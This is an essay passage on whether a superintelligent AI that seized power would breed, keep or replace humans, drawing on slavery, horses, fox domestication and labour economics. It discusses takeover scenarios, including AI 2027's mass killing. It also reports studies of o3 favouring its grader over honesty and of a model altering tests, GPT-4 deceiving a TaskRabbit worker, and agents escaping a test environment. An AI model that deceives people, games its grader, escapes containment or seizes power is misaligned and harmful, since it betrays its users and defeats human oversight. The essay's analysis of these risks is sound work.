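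An AI might instead value people's own choices and leave reproduction alone, but it could still affect births unintentionally. *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested with a good deal of uncertainty that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to humans. People decide how many children to have partly by what they can afford, so an AI that set everyone's income would influence that decision.

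### Boudry and Friederich on selfish machines

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will make AIs selfish and hungry for power. Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, descendants resemble their parents, and some individuals leave more descendants than others. Hendrycks thinks AI models meet all three conditions, and that competition between companies and between armies will favour the ruthless ones.

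In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek. They think the way selection shapes AI depends on who does the selecting. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals, while breeders can select for obedience. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AIs are domesticated, because humans decide which models to develop and release. Humans are the keepers in this case, and they breed AIs for traits. Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed one to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

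In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels questioned how reassuring the comparison with animals is. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their argument that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, whereas developers will probably select AIs for cognitive ability, which may erode it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs are no harder to control than before, though they now far outplay any grandmaster. But chess programs can only choose chess moves, so they have had no opportunity to resist control.

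Boudry goes further on his own than he did with Friederich, who he says is much more worried about AI. In *What Does AI Want?* (July 2026), Boudry argues that an AI's goals are narrow targets with no sense of self or wish to survive behind them. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that agents running on OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader attributed this to very competent pursuit of a given task, not malice. That fits Boudry's view, but it also suggests that an AI with a narrow goal may break into other people's property to pursue it.

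An AI could harm people without wanting to dominate them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this by far the most likely outcome. Humans have wiped out many species by clearing forests for farmland, without wanting to dominate them. This reply assumes that an AI's goals would require enough resources to use up the world's supply, which Boudry doubts. The joint paper doesn't settle this, because it deliberately leaves out the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and acquire resources.

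If Boudry and Friederich are right, an AI takeover is less likely, but the prediction about what an AI would do after one doesn't change. Their argument does make one kind of keeper less plausible. Some slaveholders enjoyed being masters, and an AI without the drives of an evolved animal probably wouldn't keep humans for that reason.

### Rob Sparrow on kind masters

The philosopher Rob Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if the AI that took power over them was kind, and that Minsky was wrong to think they would be lucky to become its pets. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests. A master who never interferes still dominates, because he could start at any time. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can effectively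 challenge it, as citizens can challenge a government and in the last resort overthrow it, but humans could not overthrow a superintelligence.

Rose Williams's experience supports this. That Hawkins treated her decently in most other ways gave her no means of refusing Rufus.

Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone, people would still be at its mercy as long as it had the power to harm them. They would be free only if it was unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, because its idea of human interests might be wrong.

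Some people reject Pettit's account and hold that freedom just means that nobody stops you. On their view, a couple that the AI never stops from having children is as free as any couple today. Sparrow's position is stronger where children are concerned, because people who start a family need to know that nobody will change the rules halfway through. But domination is a poor measure of how well a life goes. Most people would rather have a kind keeper than a cruel one, and Sparrow himself accepts that there might be circumstances in which humans should agree to become an AI's pets.

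An AI that could alter people might also make them like their situation. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) recalls the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and recommends cuts of its own body to diners. He suggests, half seriously, that developers should aim for that level of submission in AI. If an AI did the same to humans, their contentment would be no evidence that it was treating them well.

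### How an AI differs from human keepers

Slaveholders and eugenicists belonged to the same species as the people whose births they controlled, which explains much of what they did. Slaveholders fathered children by women they owned, and eugenicists worried about families they considered good marrying into bad ones. An AI could not have children with humans and would have no bloodline to protect. It might also lack the sympathy that sometimes restrained human keepers. These differences make it harder to predict from an AI's aims how it would control human reproduction, because all the evidence about how keepers' aims affect their conduct comes from humans.

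A slaveholder lived off the people he owned, while an AI with enough robots might not need anyone's work. In that case the argument would not predict breeding for numbers, since that prediction applies only to keepers who value what people produce. But people whom an AI didn't need would be in a weaker position than enslaved people were, because they could not put pressure on it by refusing to work.

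The length of a human generation also matters, mainly because it affects which method a keeper would choose. Few slaveholders owned the same family for long enough to change its inherited traits much. A patient AI that lasted for centuries could do so by selective breeding, while an impatient one would probably edit genes instead. However, AI systems change much faster than humans, which weakens the inference from a keeper's aims. Developers now replace their models within months, but a breeding programme needs someone to keep the same aim for a century. Governments can also change course quickly, as Singapore's did when it dropped its school priority for graduates' children after about a year. Unless an AI could pass on its goals to its successors, its aims when a child was born might be a poor guide to how its successors would treat that child's children.

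Outside law and opinion also constrained human keepers. Parliament ended the British slave trade, American courts struck down several early sterilisation laws, and voters in Singapore turned against the graduate mothers scheme. After a takeover, only other AIs could restrain an AI. Without them, its aims would probably predict its conduct better than a human keeper's did, because it would not have to compromise with anyone.

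## An AI that valued human labour

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need human labour. In June 1863 Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote a half-joking letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He claimed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people would one day be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off. He argued that farmers on the whole treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and that machines would depend on people to fuel them, mend them, break up the dead ones for parts and build new ones.

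On this account the machines would have a reason to want more people, since every new steam engine needed somebody to stoke it. But Butler was inconsistent about how long the need would last. He wrote that people would always build the new machines, and then, a few lines later, that machines might eventually reproduce by themselves, because people would like nothing more than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". The machines would then lose their reason to be kind to people. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

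In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks AI would have little reason to fight people over the Earth, because electronics work better in a cold vacuum than in a warm, damp atmosphere. The planet's main attraction for an AI would be its people and the materials they dig up. Stock imagines a not very bright AI deciding to have people build its power stations and chip factories and mine its rare earth minerals, a job too messy for robots, while letting them think it was their own idea. People already do all of this cheaply. They might also be worth keeping in case of a crisis that machines couldn't handle.

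Stock's case is a good reason not to kill people, at least for now, but a weak reason to breed them. At present an AI would have to do little to maintain its workforce, because people feed themselves and bring up their own children. It would take an interest in births only if there were too few to supply the workers it needed. That could happen eventually, since in more than half of the world's countries women now have too few children to keep the population steady. But the world has more than three billion workers, and many do jobs that an AI might have no use for. If it needed more miners, it could get them much sooner by closing shops and offices than by waiting for babies to grow up.

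Stock also describes how an AI could get rid of people if it tired of them, though he doesn't expect it to. It would wait a hundred years while people built robots that could do everything humans do, then switch itself off until almost everyone had starved, and start up again. Even an AI with that plan might welcome births for the first few decades, but it would have no use for a child born in the ninetieth year.

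### The cost of a twenty-year childhood

An AI that followed the rear-or-buy rule would usually be comparing a child with a machine. It could copy a trained program in minutes, whereas a human takes about twenty years to grow up. Bringing up a child in the United States costs a middle-income family roughly $300,000. Suppose that an AI spent the same amount, at $15,000 a year for twenty years. Leaving out child deaths and the mother's lost work, the formula used for slaveholders gives these costs:

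| Yearly return on the AI's other investments | Cost of one worker at age twenty |
|---|---|
| None | $300,000 |
| 8 per cent | $686,000 |
| 20 per cent | $2.8 million |
| 100 per cent | $15.7 billion |

The huge figure in the last row would follow if a robot factory could build another every year. One factory would then become about a million in the time it takes a child to grow up, and the money the AI spent on the child in the first year could have bought a share of all those factories instead. An AI could spend much less on a child than American parents do. At $2,000 a year, the worker would cost about $92,000 with an 8 per cent return, but still $2 billion if investments doubled every year.

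An AI that wanted labour would therefore breed humans for numbers only if three conditions held:

1. A person's work was worth more to it than the person's upkeep, by enough to repay the childhood.
2. No substitute could do the same work more cheaply.
3. The need for the work would outlast a childhood.

The conditions fit into one inequality. Let v be the yearly value of the person's work, m the yearly cost of a machine that could do it, k the person's upkeep and p the chance that the AI will still need the work when the child is grown. Let A be the value, at the start of a career, of receiving one dollar a year until the end of it. The AI gains by rearing the child if:

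p × (min(v, m) − k) × A > rearing cost

Here min(v, m) is the smaller of v and m. We use the smaller value because work is never worth more to a buyer than the cheapest other way of getting it done costs. With an 8 per cent return and a forty-year career, A is about 11.9. If upkeep stays at $15,000 a year and the need is certain to last, the work must be worth at least about $73,000 a year, and no machine must be able to do it for less. If the need has only an even chance of lasting, the figure rises to about $130,000.

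For adults who are already alive, the cost of raising them has already been paid, so keeping them at work is profitable whenever their work is worth more than $15,000 a year. If it is worth between $15,000 and $73,000, the AI would want to keep its existing workers but not want them to have children. It might even prevent births, since pregnancy and child care take adults away from work. German officials had the same incentive in 1943, when they pressed foreign workers to have abortions. An AI could therefore value human labour quite highly and still let the human population die out.

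### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots cannot yet replace people in most physical work, but they are improving quickly. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of the model at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into the right containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. The trial was a proof of concept, and sorting brackets is a small part of building a car.

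General-purpose language models can also control robots, with much more uneven results. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models left only five dishes in the rack in total, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine and left it there.

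Like Butler's machines, an AI that seized power in December 2026 would need people. It would have to keep them running power stations, mines and chip factories. The first two conditions would hold for many jobs. The third is much harder to meet, because a child conceived that month would not turn twenty until 2047. The AI would have to expect robots to remain worse or more expensive than people for another two decades.

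Recent forecasts of that kind have been inaccurate. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what simple robots could manage. He had assumed that putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter required a sense of touch, but a company called Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings, so people's work now includes training robots to work without human help.

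AI systems have also begun to hire people for jobs they can't do themselves. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a picture puzzle designed to keep bots out, after telling the worker that it had poor eyesight. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for errands that need a body, and far more people signed up than there were jobs. These agents were spending their owners' money on their owners' business, so the arrangement is closer to ordinary employment than to an AI wanting workers of its own. An AI may also need people only briefly. By late 2024, software from researchers at ETH Zurich could solve one of the most common kinds of picture puzzle every time. The AIs in *AI 2027* likewise employ people only until they have enough robots.

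### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Economists have an old reason to think that people could still find work alongside machines that were better at everything. It comes from David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is more efficient at making every product. Suppose a robot and a person can each spend an hour making circuit boards or doing repairs:

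| | Boards per hour | Repairs per hour | Boards given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to do one repair, it could make ten boards. The person could make only one board in the time they take to do a repair, so economists would say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs. If the person does repairs for five boards each, the robot's owner gives up five boards per repair instead of ten, and the person earns five boards in an hour instead of making one. Any rate between one and ten boards per repair leaves both of them better off.

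So there is always some price at which it pays to trade, but the person may not be able to live on it. Suppose a robot costs $20 an hour to run, including a share of what it cost to build. If it does ten repairs an hour, each costs $2, and nobody who can get another robot will pay a person more than $2 an hour. If food and shelter cost the equivalent of $3 for every hour worked, the person starves, even though the comparative advantage is unchanged.

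In Ricardo's argument, the number of workers on each side is fixed. A single robot's time is scarce, so it makes sense to leave the repairs to somebody else. But if an AI can build any number of robots, the scarce things are energy, land and materials, which people also use. The person in the example is then worth keeping only if keeping them takes less than a tenth of the resources needed to run a robot for the same hours.

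A human body runs on about 100 watts, less than many AI chips, but solar panels on the land that feeds one person could power machines that draw 2,000 watts or more. Crops typically store less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them as food, while a good solar panel turns more than 20 per cent of it into electricity.

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not who gets the proceeds. An AI that owned its workers could set them to repairs and keep everything they produced beyond their upkeep, as slaveholders did. So for people kept by an AI, the usual argument about wages matters less than whether they produce enough to cover their upkeep.

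### Tabarrok and his critics

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argues that human labour will keep its value even if AI can do every task that people do now. He points out that machines have taken over almost all the work people did in 1800, yet workers still receive roughly half of national income, as they did then. He gives three reasons for his view. People and AIs will be good at different things, so extra AIs will make people more productive in their specialities. Better tools and more capital will raise people's output, as tractors did for farmers. People will also own the AIs and spend much of the new wealth on things that other people make or do.

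His critics mostly answer that an AI need not match people's pattern of strengths to replace them, because buyers choose whatever does the job for the least money. If an engine is a hundred times better than a horse at hauling and only ten times better at ploughing, the two are not perfect substitutes, but the engine still replaces the horse at both. The critics also stress that AIs can be copied. If people kept an edge in some niche, it would be profitable to make more machines for that niche until the edge was gone, unless it was large enough to cover the huge difference in cost between producing another human worker and another machine. Tabarrok accepts that comparative advantage alone does not guarantee anyone enough to eat, and calls his argument plausible rather than a mathematical proof.

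He was writing about an economy that people still control. After a takeover, his third reason disappears, because the AI would decide how to spend the wealth. His second becomes much weaker, because an AI with a better tool could give it to a robot instead of a person. His first is weakened least, because for some years there might well be jobs, perhaps fiddly work with cloth, that people did more cheaply than machines. That would be a reason to keep some adults at work, but it would be a reason to raise children only if the work were worth much more than the workers' upkeep.

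### What happened to the horses

Butler compared future humans to horses when horses were still indispensable. The number of horses in the United States kept growing for another half-century, partly because railways created more short-distance haulage to and from stations. Census takers counted 19.8 million horses on American farms in 1910 and about the same in 1920. Then tractors, lorries and cars replaced them, and the number fell to 13.5 million in 1930 and 5.4 million in 1950. By 1959 farms had about 3 million horses and mules together, down from 24 million in 1910.

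Owners sent many horses to slaughter, some for pet food, but they also bred fewer. A foal can't do a full day's work for three or four years, so a farmer in 1920 who expected to buy a tractor by 1924 had no reason to breed a mare, even if the horses he already owned were still worth feeding. The population could collapse without anyone disliking horses. Humans take longer to grow old enough to work, so a keeper would have to foresee a need for them twenty years ahead instead of four.

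The number of horses later recovered somewhat. The American Horse Council, an industry body, estimated 9.2 million in 2005 and 6.6 million in 2023. These estimates include animals that farm censuses missed, so they exaggerate the recovery. People keep most of these horses for riding, shows and racing. Breeders choose the parents for speed, looks or temperament, so for many horses the end of useful work meant a change from breeding for numbers to breeding for traits.

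Yudkowsky and Soares draw a bleaker lesson in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They say the number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent, and that a similar fall in the number of people would be the worst event in human history. They think horses could have fared worse. If someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride, there would be even fewer real ones. In their view, people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it would eventually find a better use for the matter and energy each person takes up.

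This may be right about the end point, but it ignores how long the AI would take to reach it. Horses stayed useful for decades after the first engines, and for most of that time there were more of them than ever. A human population could grow in the same way if an AI took power while it was short of robots and then lost the means of making them, perhaps in a war that destroyed the world's few advanced chip factories. Humans can reproduce without those factories, and an AI that expected the shortage to last for a generation could satisfy all three conditions. This is the most plausible route to an AI breeding humans for numbers, though the AI would have to be strong enough to rule people but too weak to restore robot production.

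### Institutions that need people's work

People could lose the protection that comes from being needed even if no AI seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they could not function without them. Companies needed workers and customers. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and so had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, that pressure weakens. The paper compares this to states that get their revenue from oil and can ignore their citizens. It also suggests that the losses would reinforce each other, because people with less economic power would find it harder to get laws passed to protect what they had left.

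Norway is an obvious exception, since it has a great deal of oil and looks after its people very well. Most rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who have largely stopped working. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such arrangements become less secure when nobody in power has a material reason to maintain them. It would take a long time to find out whether this is right.

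The history of slavery suggests a limit to their argument. Jamaican planters needed people's work more than any modern government does, and they worked many of them to death because replacements were cheap. Being needed helps people mainly when they can withhold their work and the keeper can't easily get it elsewhere. Enslaved Jamaicans withheld their work on a large scale once, at Christmas 1831, when tens of thousands went on strike. The strike became a revolt, which the authorities crushed, but it helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery. An AI with even a moderate number of robots could hold out against a strike much longer than a sugar planter could.

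An AI that valued human labour might still treat people very badly. Someone whose work is worth slightly more than their upkeep, and whom the AI doesn't intend to replace with another human, is in some ways worse off than a slave whose children the owner wants. The AI would have no reason to preserve that person's health past the date it expected robots to arrive.

### People kept as emergency repairers

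Stock's idea of people as insurance involves a different kind of need, which could last indefinitely but employ hardly anyone. Suppose an AI can do all its ordinary work with machines but needs a backup in case of a rare disaster, such as a software fault that every machine shares. Spare robots would need less upkeep than people, but the same fault might disable them. Humans don't run on that software, so they might still be able to walk to the power station and restart it.

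An AI would treat this protection as insurance and spend up to the chance of the disaster multiplied by the loss. To use invented figures, if a failure that only people could repair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cost the AI the equivalent of $100 trillion, the AI should be willing to spend up to $10 billion a year. At $15,000 a year each, that would keep about 670,000 people. The AI would probably want fewer, since the first ten thousand repairers would add far more protection than the last ten thousand. There are now more than eight billion people, so keeping even 670,000 would mean a fall of over 99.99 per cent.

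The AI would want enough births to replace its repairers and no more. This is closer to preservation breeding, which means managing births to keep a population as it is, as zoos do with rare species. The AI would also have some interest in traits. Docile people would be easier to keep, but in an emergency that no machine could handle, it would need people who could improvise and act without instructions.

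Skills would matter more than genes. In Stock's story of the AI that switches itself off, people die because a century of help has left them unable to farm or mend anything, and such people would be useless as insurance. To keep its repairers capable, an AI would have to let them grow their own food, maintain their own tools and practise running equipment without its help. This is the scheme's weak point, because a community that could do all that would also be much better able to resist the AI.

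## An AI that valued particular human properties

People kept horses for pleasure after tractors replaced them on farms. An AI with plenty of robots might likewise still want something about humans, such as their approval, docility or variety. People might be safer with such an AI than with one that wanted only their labour, because robots could take over the work. However, the AI could want that one property without wanting humans as they are, just as racehorse breeders want speed and have little use for slow horses.

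### How training could produce a taste for approval

Developers train a modern AI by rewarding some behaviour rather than writing aims directly into it, and the system may learn to pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they meant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions two well-known examples. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to run to the right. Software meant to find pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them, because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others.

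Human approval could easily become a proxy, since developers use it to measure success. Suppose a company asks people to rate a model's answers and trains the model to get higher ratings. The company wants answers that are true and useful, and people usually rate those highly. But they also give high ratings to flattery and to confident mistakes they don't notice. Training rewards whatever gets high ratings, so the model may end up aiming at approval instead of truth or usefulness.

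*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, suggests how such an aim could outlast its original purpose. A model might first learn to impress and flatter people as a way of being a helpful assistant. Working out each time why flattery helps takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so further training gradually removes that step. The model then wants to impress people for its own sake, much as someone who starts saving for retirement might become a miser. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they are unsure what goes on inside these systems, and they describe other possibilities too.

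### OpenAI's o3 and its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether training makes a model give more weight to satisfying its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal this, because when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to satisfy the grader acts the same as one that aims to do what the developers intend.

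The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and manuals about a world in which the grader liked one style of code and somebody else, such as OpenAI's leadership, liked the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the style that the grader liked in its documents, it was following the grader. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had little other reason to prefer either.

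They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that built up its abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. The model's choices changed much less over the run when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everybody.

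Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
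| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its word if it thought the grader wanted honesty. Otherwise it usually broke its word, even though the documents in those cases said OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave o3 a reason to falsify a regulatory report.

They also tested a smaller OpenAI model that another group had trained on coding tasks, and that had learned to get high scores by altering the tests. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preference in coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model, although the documents never mentioned the tricks it had learned. In a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

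This is good evidence that training can make a model attend to its grader, though the o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. It is much weaker evidence about lasting goals. Højmark and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. After a takeover, the first might keep seeking approval indefinitely, but the second would have no reason to please anyone.

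The grader in these experiments was also software. An AI that permanently wanted to please the grader could keep that software running and do without people. For humans to matter to the AI, it would have to come to value approval from humans or from something resembling them.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* imagines an AI that values particular human properties. A fictional company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the committee in charge votes six to four to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

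At first the AI needs human labour. In 2028 people who have lost their jobs take very well-paid work building robot factories, and Agent-5 guides them through every detail using phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs secretly settle their differences by designing a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve everyone. By then people have realised that they are obsolete. A few still sell the robots scrap, such as old equipment. Everyone else lives on a luxurious basic income or pretends to do their old job.

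The factories keep spreading, and by the middle of 2030 the remaining people are in the way. Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

In the scenario, data centres and laboratories cover the Earth by 2035. There are also engineered, human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", who sit in something like an office all day, look at reports of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything. They exist because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Most of its other drives concern research, knowledge and power.

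AI 2027 is a scenario that presents one of many possible futures, with uncertainty that increases substantially after 2026. It also includes an ending in which humans stay in control, and considers it quite plausible that an AI like Agent-4 would keep most people alive. It doesn't say how many of the creatures there are or whether they have children. The scenario is still useful because it follows one AI from wanting human labour to wanting a particular human property, approval. The AI hires people while it needs workers, but when it wants approval it makes creatures that approve more reliably than human office workers, who would get bored, ask awkward questions or go home.

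The AI never breeds humans. The corgi comparison describes how different the creatures are from people, not how the AI made them. People turned wolves into corgis over thousands of years, whereas Consensus-1 has its creatures within five years of killing everybody. A footnote in *AI 2027* likens Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart to the "conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, who can "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". Lewis was writing in 1943 about human planners using eugenics and propaganda. He argued that humanity's power to remake itself would really be the power of a few people over everyone born after them.

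Nate Soares told a bleaker story in 2023, which he reprints in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It. An engineer who values complexity doubts that an AI's values would be simple, and is pleased. The AI then breaks loose. It burns every living thing for fuel, takes other stars apart and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human-shaped, and their dances exaggerate whatever features happened to satisfy the drives the AI picked up in training. No two of their utterances are alike. Nobody watches the shows, and the AI has no feelings.

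Soares was answering people who assume that an AI with complicated aims would produce a worthwhile future. The parable shows how that assumption could fail, but it isn't evidence of how likely that is. In both stories the AI has kept a fragment of humanity but got rid of the people, so there are no human births for it to control.

### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known experiment in breeding an animal to suit its keeper began in Siberia in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to know whether selecting silver foxes for tameness alone would give them other features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats. His colleague Lyudmila Trut took over when he died in 1985.

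*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it, and the team graded it for tameness when it was seven or eight months old. By the 1990s the team typically allowed no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females to breed. Undark's *The Fox in the Time Machine* (2019) puts the overall share at about a tenth. The team did not train the foxes and kept most of them in cages with little human contact, so that any tameness would come from breeding.

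In the sixth generation, some pups began to whimper for attention and lick the experimenters like dogs. The team called these pups the "domesticated elite". Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* gives the elite's share of that generation, and Trut gives the later figures. The last column shows how long the same number of human generations would take, at 25 years each.

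| Generation | Elite foxes | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 150 years |
| 10 | 18% | 250 years |
| 20 | 35% | 500 years |
| 30 to 35 | 70 to 80% | 750 to 875 years |

Each generation of foxes took only about a year. A keeper that copied the scheme with people would also need very large families. If only a fifth of daughters and a twentieth of sons became parents, each mother would need ten children to keep the population steady, and each father would have children by four women.

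Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) challenged the usual account of the experiment in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They showed that the foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island, Canada, had bred since the late nineteenth century. A fur promoter supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928, and a 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his farm's foxes. Some of the Canadian foxes already had white patches, and a few had floppy ears. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), a later genetic study co-authored by Trut, found that the Siberian foxes were not meaningfully different in origin from other farm-bred foxes, according to the University of Illinois.

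The criticism mainly damages the claim that breeding for tameness produced the ears and coats, and even that damage is disputed. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that Lord and colleagues set their criteria for a domestication trait too strictly. Nobody in this exchange denies that the foxes became much friendlier. But Belyaev began with calm animals from a line that had lived on farms for decades, as Trut had acknowledged. When he tried the same experiment with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up. The table may therefore be too optimistic for a keeper whose animals hated being kept.

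Breeding the foxes for traits their keepers liked also made them dependent on those keepers. Trut reports that they snarled at one another as they competed for human attention. Several escaped for days at a time, but all came back. She thought they probably could not have survived in the wild.

### Why an AI would edit or build instead

An AI that wanted friendlier humans could breed them selectively, as Belyaev did with foxes, which would take 750 years, or it could edit embryos and change every child in the next generation. Editing could also introduce characteristics that no living person has. If the AI didn't need human children, it could build creatures that were useful as soon as it made them.

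One advantage of breeding is that the breeder doesn't need to understand the genes. Belyaev only had to see which foxes approached his hand. Thousands of genetic variants probably influence human temperament, most very slightly, and an AI would have to identify many of them before it could edit reliably. Until then, it could choose among embryos. An AI capable of taking over the world could probably work out the genetics much faster than it could breed thirty generations of people.

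*Are we the Wolves now?* suggests that an AI might begin subtly, by encouraging people with its preferred traits to have children together. Matchmaking alone would achieve little. If calm people married other calm people but everyone had as many children as before, there would be more very calm people and more very excitable ones, but the average would stay the same. The AI would also have to get calm couples to have more children than excitable ones, which people would be more likely to notice.

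### Other things with the same property

An AI that values humans only for a particular property will accept anything else that has it, just as someone who wants only sweetness can use saccharin instead of sugar.

Suppose an AI values approval and, to use invented figures, a person costs $15,000 a year to keep, is awake for sixteen hours a day and spends a tenth of that time approving of the AI. Each hour of approval then costs about $26. If the AI breeds or edits people until they approve all day long, the cost falls to about $2.60. But if a program that only approves costs 10 cents an hour to run, the AI has no reason to keep even the improved people. Breeding for traits would be a stage on the way to replacing people, and the AI might well skip it.

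Eugenicists would not have gone that far. Galton wanted abler people, preferably English ones, and a clever machine would not have satisfied him. Some people are less attached to humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training that most AI companies now use, asking whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. If intelligence is all that matters, humans can be replaced by anything else that has it.

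An AI's insistence that the approval come from humans would protect people only if its idea of a human was close to ours. Many biologists classify dogs as a kind of grey wolf. By that definition, someone who replaced every wild wolf with several corgis could truthfully report that there were more wolves than before. An AI that counted anything that looked and talked roughly like a human as one could make the same claim about humans after replacing them with the creatures in *AI 2027*.

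People are safer if the AI values a combination of properties that is hard to find in anything else. If an AI wanted beings with human bodies, human history, real feelings and the ability to surprise it, it would find few substitutes for people. It would also have less reason to breed them selectively, since selecting hard for one quality tends to weaken the others.

### Docility, approval and variety

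Tyson's joke about breeding docile humans assumed that the machines would have some other reason to want humans. Docility by itself gives an AI no reason to keep people, because having no people would also prevent disobedience. If the AI had another reason to keep humans, docile ones would be easier to manage, and it might regard the birth of a rebellious child as a loss. But a superintelligence with secure control would have little to fear from rebels, so breeding for docility might not be worth the trouble.

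Docile people might still want most of what other people want. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of animals kept for fur, discusses an experiment that selected red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans. The birds became calmer and more tolerant of one another, but they were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. If humans responded the same way, a docile population would complain less about losing control of its births but mind it almost as much. An AI that judged people's welfare by their complaints would therefore underestimate the harm.

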